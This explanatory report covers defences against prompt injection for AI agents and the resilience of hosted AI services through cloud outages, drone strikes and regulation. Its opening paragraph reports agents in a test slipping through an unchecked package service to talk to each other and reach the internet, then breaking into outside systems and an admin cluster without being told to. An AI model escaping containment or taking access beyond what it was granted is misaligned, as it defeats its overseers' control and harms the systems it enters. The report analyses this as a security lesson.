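One objection to relying on the system around a model is that a capable enough model will break out of it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents did something like this during internal tests in which the company had disabled some of the models' safeguards. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and get onto the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, though no outside attacker had told them to. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the barrier was badly built, because the package service could send requests that nobody checked. That diagnosis seems right, but OpenAI has more expertise than most companies that use agents, so the incident also shows how hard it is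 to check every route.

### What strict designs cost in usefulness

People use agents largely because agents can work out what to do from what they find. To set up an unfamiliar program, for example, an agent has to read the installation guide and follow it. CaMeL's planner can't write those steps in advance because it hasn't seen the guide. FIDES can open the guide, but may then have to ask permission for each important command. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that a ban on following instructions in documents would be too strict for many tasks.

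One suggestion is that an agent could give more trust to a guide that its publisher has digitally signed. A signature shows who wrote the guide but not that its commands are safe, so someone still has to decide which publishers to trust. A model could turn the user's request into a policy automatically, but an error by that model would weaken every check that relied on the policy. Labels can also become too restrictive. Under FIDES's rule, each document the agent reads can shrink but never expand the group of people who may see its output, so after reading many documents, the agent might not be allowed to send its results to anyone but its user.

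The objection is strong for open-ended work like programming and research, but much weaker for routine jobs whose steps are known in advance, such as filing invoices or sending a named document. A company could use a fixed plan for the routine jobs and keep its more flexible agents away from secrets and payments. David C goes further and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

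Companies have little basis for choosing between permission systems for AI agents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems are hard to compare because they share no formal definition of security. For example, one system lets users change the policy through their prompts, while another uses two agents in a more structured arrangement. The AgentDojo benchmark allows a rough comparison, but it contains only 97 tasks, and designers can tune their systems to it.

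### Designs in commercial use

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers can therefore use FIDES, but the announcement doesn't show how many do. It also says that most agents in production rely on a defensive instruction to the model or a hand-written list of what is allowed. Microsoft has also built prototypes that add labels to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. It is less clear whether any commercial product uses CaMeL.

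Other well-known products mix several weaker safeguards. Claude Code combines permission rules with a model that assesses the agent's actions, and users can add a sandbox. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can read without asking but asks the user before taking other actions. Gavish (2026) of Google writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

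## Keeping hosted AI running through outages and attacks

An agent that is safe from prompt injection is still useless if its user can't reach the model. In October and November 2025, faults at two infrastructure companies disrupted ChatGPT and other AI services. In March 2026, drones damaged cloud data centres in the Gulf so badly that Amazon expected the recovery to take months. Customers can prepare for outages with a second provider, a small model of their own, or staff who can work without AI. These measures help less than simple calculations suggest, because services that look separate often fail together. Spare copies of a model also give thieves more places to steal it from.

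### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers to other businesses from groups of data centres called regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites close enough to back each other up. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing fault in the software that updates the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. For resilience, AWS ran three copies of the program that applies new address lists, each in a different zone. After one copy applied the newest list, another copy, which was running unusually slowly, overwrote it with an old list. The faster copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left the database with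 no addresses, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. This conflict couldn't have happened with a single copy, so the fault came partly from a measure meant to prevent outages.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but full recovery took about 14.5 hours because other systems had failed in the meantime. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of those servers at once, but the attempts timed out and new ones kept joining the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. New virtual machines then started without working network connections, and automatic health checks took healthy equipment out of service. Engineers had to turn off automatic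 failover to get that capacity back.

SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+ among the affected services. Converge Digest adds SageMaker, AWS's platform for building and running machine-learning models.

Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, but using another region didn't always prevent disruption. For about an hour and a half, customers around the world couldn't use one type of login to query Redshift, another AWS database, because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

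### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up traffic and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, it began to show visitors error pages instead of its customers' sites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate entries for a list of traits used to detect bots. The list normally has about 60 entries, but the faulty one exceeded the limit of 200 in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. Cloudflare sends out a new list every few minutes to respond to new bots, so the faulty one spread quickly.

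The newer version of the software, which crashed, was written in Rust. Rust prevents memory errors, but programmers still have to decide how a program handles a bad file, and they could have made this one keep using the last good list. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots would have turned away many real people.

Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At first, only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. They put back an old list, which restored most traffic by 14:30 and everything by 17:06.

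ThousandEyes, Cisco's network monitoring service, reports that the Cloudflare outage affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models were presumably still working, but many customers couldn't reach them. A company that kept Anthropic as its backup for OpenAI could have lost both at once. Cloudflare customers who wanted to route their traffic around it also had trouble, because Cloudflare's login page relied on one of the failed services.

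Some people improvise during an outage, and their workarounds can weaken security long after the service is back. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask afterwards, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services, and whether anyone planned to undo those changes.

### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

AWS confirmed in early March 2026 that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn (2026) says Iranian drones or missiles struck all three sites, but AWS's account is more specific. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. The outages affected banking and payments.

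The zones in an AWS region are within 100 kilometres of each other. That separation protects against a fire or a local power cut, but not against a country that can attack all of them. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, so backup plans that relied on a single region failed. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026), so a customer whose backup was there might have had to move twice.

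At the end of April, Amazon still expected recovery to take several months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In an update that StatusGator reproduces, AWS said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The strikes disrupted far fewer services than the software fault in Virginia, but for much longer.

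### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had technical failures in November 2026. Microsoft's outage interrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, along with email and other office tools. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

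In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) says that hasty patches for flaws found by AI reportedly caused the aviation and banking outages. Both accounts could be true, since organisations can make separate mistakes under the same pressure. If Boguslaw is right, finding flaws faster can make systems less reliable. An operator could reduce that risk by installing each patch on a few machines first, though the rest would stay vulnerable for longer.

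### How much a second provider helps

Suppose a company's AI assistant works only when four things do: its own software, a network service such as Cloudflare, a cloud region and a model. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the assistant works 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, of the time and is down about 35 hours a year.

If the company adds a completely separate second set that also works 99.6% of the time, both are down together for 0.004² of the year, or about 8 minutes. But the two sets may share a database region or a network provider. If a tenth of each set's downtime comes from failures that hit both, those shared failures cause 3.5 hours of downtime a year, and separate failures that happen to overlap bring the total to about 3.6 hours.

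| Arrangement | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One set of four components | 35 hours |
| Two independent sets | 8 minutes |
| Two sets that share a tenth of their downtime | 3.6 hours |
| The same, with nine switches a year that take 10 minutes each | 5.1 hours |

A third provider with the same weak points would do little about most of those 5.1 hours. The company would gain more by finding out what its two providers have in common and practising the switch between them. If the switch failed one time in ten, it would cause about as much downtime as the shared failures do.

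These figures are also long-run averages, so a single outage can last longer than the downtime expected in a year. A component that works 99.9% of the time is down for less than nine hours a year on average, but AWS needed 14.5 hours to recover from one fault.

### Checkpoints and spare capacity

Training and serving a model need different kinds of recovery. A training run restarts from its latest checkpoint after a failure, so operators have to decide how often to save one. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work. A standard approximation for the best interval is

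T = √(2 × C × M),

where C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Suppose saving takes one minute and a failure interrupts the run every three hours, roughly the rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 model in 2024. The best interval is then about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10% of its time to saving and repeated work. With hourly checkpoints, it would lose about 18%. Saving in the background reduces the loss further.

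A chatbot can retry a failed request, but repeating an agent's request may do harm. If the connection fails just after an agent pays an invoice, a restarted agent might pay it again. Ordinary software should therefore record completed actions outside the model and check that record before each payment.

A provider can move requests to another region only if the accelerators there have spare capacity. If two regions each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other can handle only five-eighths of the total demand. To survive the loss of either region without turning anyone away, both would have to run at no more than 50%, which leaves a lot of expensive hardware idle. With three regions, each could run at up to 67%. A cheaper option is to decide in advance which work can wait. During its outage, AWS slowed background jobs in one service so that requests from waiting users could go first.

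### Falling back on another model

Moving to another region keeps the same model, but moving to another provider usually changes it. The new model may format its answers differently, use tools differently or refuse requests that the old one accepted. Even versions of the same model can differ this much. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and found that the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. One reason was that the later version put formatting marks around the code, which a person could easily ignore but which stopped the code from running.

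The backup may also be less secure, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. If the backup model is more vulnerable, the company would be easier to attack during an outage, and an attacker might cause one for that reason. The backup agent should therefore have fewer permissions. For example, it could be able to draft payments but not send them.

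Companies publish little about how well such switches work in real outages. A company can measure this itself by running the same few hundred tasks on both models every month and sending a small share of its ordinary work to the backup. This also shows whether the backup's account, access keys and usage limits still work.

A smaller model on the company's own machines doesn't depend on the network or the provider. It might sort emails well but write poor contracts. If it can handle 60% of the work, the company loses as much work in a ten-hour outage as it would in a four-hour outage without the model. But the company has to maintain the machines and patch the inference server all year for a backup it rarely uses.

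Staff also need to be able to do essential work without any model. Suppose a hospital produces 200 discharge letters a day, and a doctor needs 3 minutes to check an AI draft or 12 minutes to write a letter alone. A one-day outage then adds 30 hours of work for doctors. The hospital could postpone some letters, but it should know beforehand which ones patients need that day. It can find out by turning the assistant off for an afternoon, much as a water plant can rehearse manual operation.

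Through its CI Fortify programme, CISA wants operators to prepare for a conflict in which some organisations may have to disconnect from outside networks deliberately, according to The Washington Times (2026). A hospital that disconnects immediately loses every hosted model, including its backup provider's, so nothing essential should depend on a hosted model.

### Extra copies of the weights

Each extra region that stores a copy of the weights adds about as much risk of theft as the last, but prevents much less downtime. If each site works 99.6% of the time and sites fail independently, a second one cuts downtime from 35 hours a year to 8 minutes. A third can save at most those 8 minutes. The main reason to add a third site is therefore that it could survive something that disables the other two, such as a war, so it should be far away from them.

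A provider that protects its weights in weight enclaves also can't wait for a site to fail before copying them to a new one, because the enclaves' slow outgoing links could make the copy take months.

One compromise is to keep an encrypted copy of the model's weights at the backup site and release the key only when the main site fails and the backup's chips pass attestation. Until then, a stolen copy is unusable. But the backup needs time to load the model, so this doesn't work for a backup that must take over within seconds, which needs the decrypted weights already in its accelerators. The key server can also become a single point of failure, so the provider has to duplicate it and protect the duplicates.

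Alternatively, the provider can keep its best model at a few well-guarded sites and use a weaker model as the backup elsewhere. If the backup is an open-weight model, the backup sites hold no secret weights to steal. Customers get worse answers during an outage, but many would prefer that to no answers.

Checkpoints create less conflict because recovery usually needs only the latest few. A company that deletes the older ones, or moves a small number to guarded storage, has far fewer copies to protect and loses little resilience.

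### The proposal to make AI critical infrastructure

In August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category for systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The US government recognises 16 such sectors, including dams and energy. The group's paper, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), proposes a seventeenth covering AI developers, their data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

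The group argues that many sectors depend on a few models, so one failure could affect all of them. It also points out that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and that the large transformers supplying them can take months or years to replace. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on a data centre.

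Designation would give the sector a lead agency, which would coordinate with companies, identify the most important ones and help set security standards. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense for that role. The group says AI companies would also have to report incidents under a 2022 law. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that designated sectors can get government help with security and incident response, often free of charge. But designation alone wouldn't require a company to keep a second region or test its backups. The group also wants Congress to have CISA develop enforceable standards.

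Former officials told CyberScoop that the plan would be hard to carry out. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, expects agencies to fight over which one leads. He also notes that a new programme, ANCHOR-CI, already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, formerly of CISA, says the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific systems that adversaries are most likely to attack.

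The government also declined to create a space sector in 2024, partly because space systems were already part of many other sectors. The same reasoning could apply to AI. In testimony to Congress, Montgomery (2026) treated data centres as part of the communications and information technology sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing regulator covers AI's risks adequately and that AI faces distinctive threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. This argument is reasonable for security but weaker for outages, since the failures at AWS and Cloudflare were in ordinary cloud services.

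Civil liberties are another concern. According to Boguslaw's sources, designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of AI's critics, by making it easier for companies and federal agencies to exchange information about US citizens. Such surveillance already happens without designation, which makes the worry more credible. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) shows that police scan social media for posts against data centres. Any new arrangement should limit information sharing to attacks and technical faults.

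A lead agency could still map the dependencies that the main AI companies share, which a single customer can't do. Such a map might have shown before November 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a network supplier. The government could probably start with the most important AI companies, using ANCHOR-CI, without first settling what counts as the AI sector.

### How financial regulators treat critical suppliers

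Financial regulators already address this kind of shared dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems, and have an exit plan for each supplier that supports an important function.

European supervisors designate a supplier as critical based on how many financial companies rely on it, how much harm its failure would cause and how easily customers could replace it. They can then inspect the supplier, demand documents and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. As a last resort, if a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service.

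The supervisors published their first list on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. It named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector. Those suppliers must then test their resilience and report serious incidents to regulators. The United States has no equivalent list, but a 1962 law lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

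This approach suits AI fairly well because it is based on how much customers rely on a supplier, so regulators don't have to define an AI sector. They could add an AI company to the European list once enough banks depended on its models. The threat to make banks leave a supplier is less convincing, since few companies could replace AWS at short notice. A bank's plan for leaving a model is similarly weak if the bank has never run its work on the replacement.
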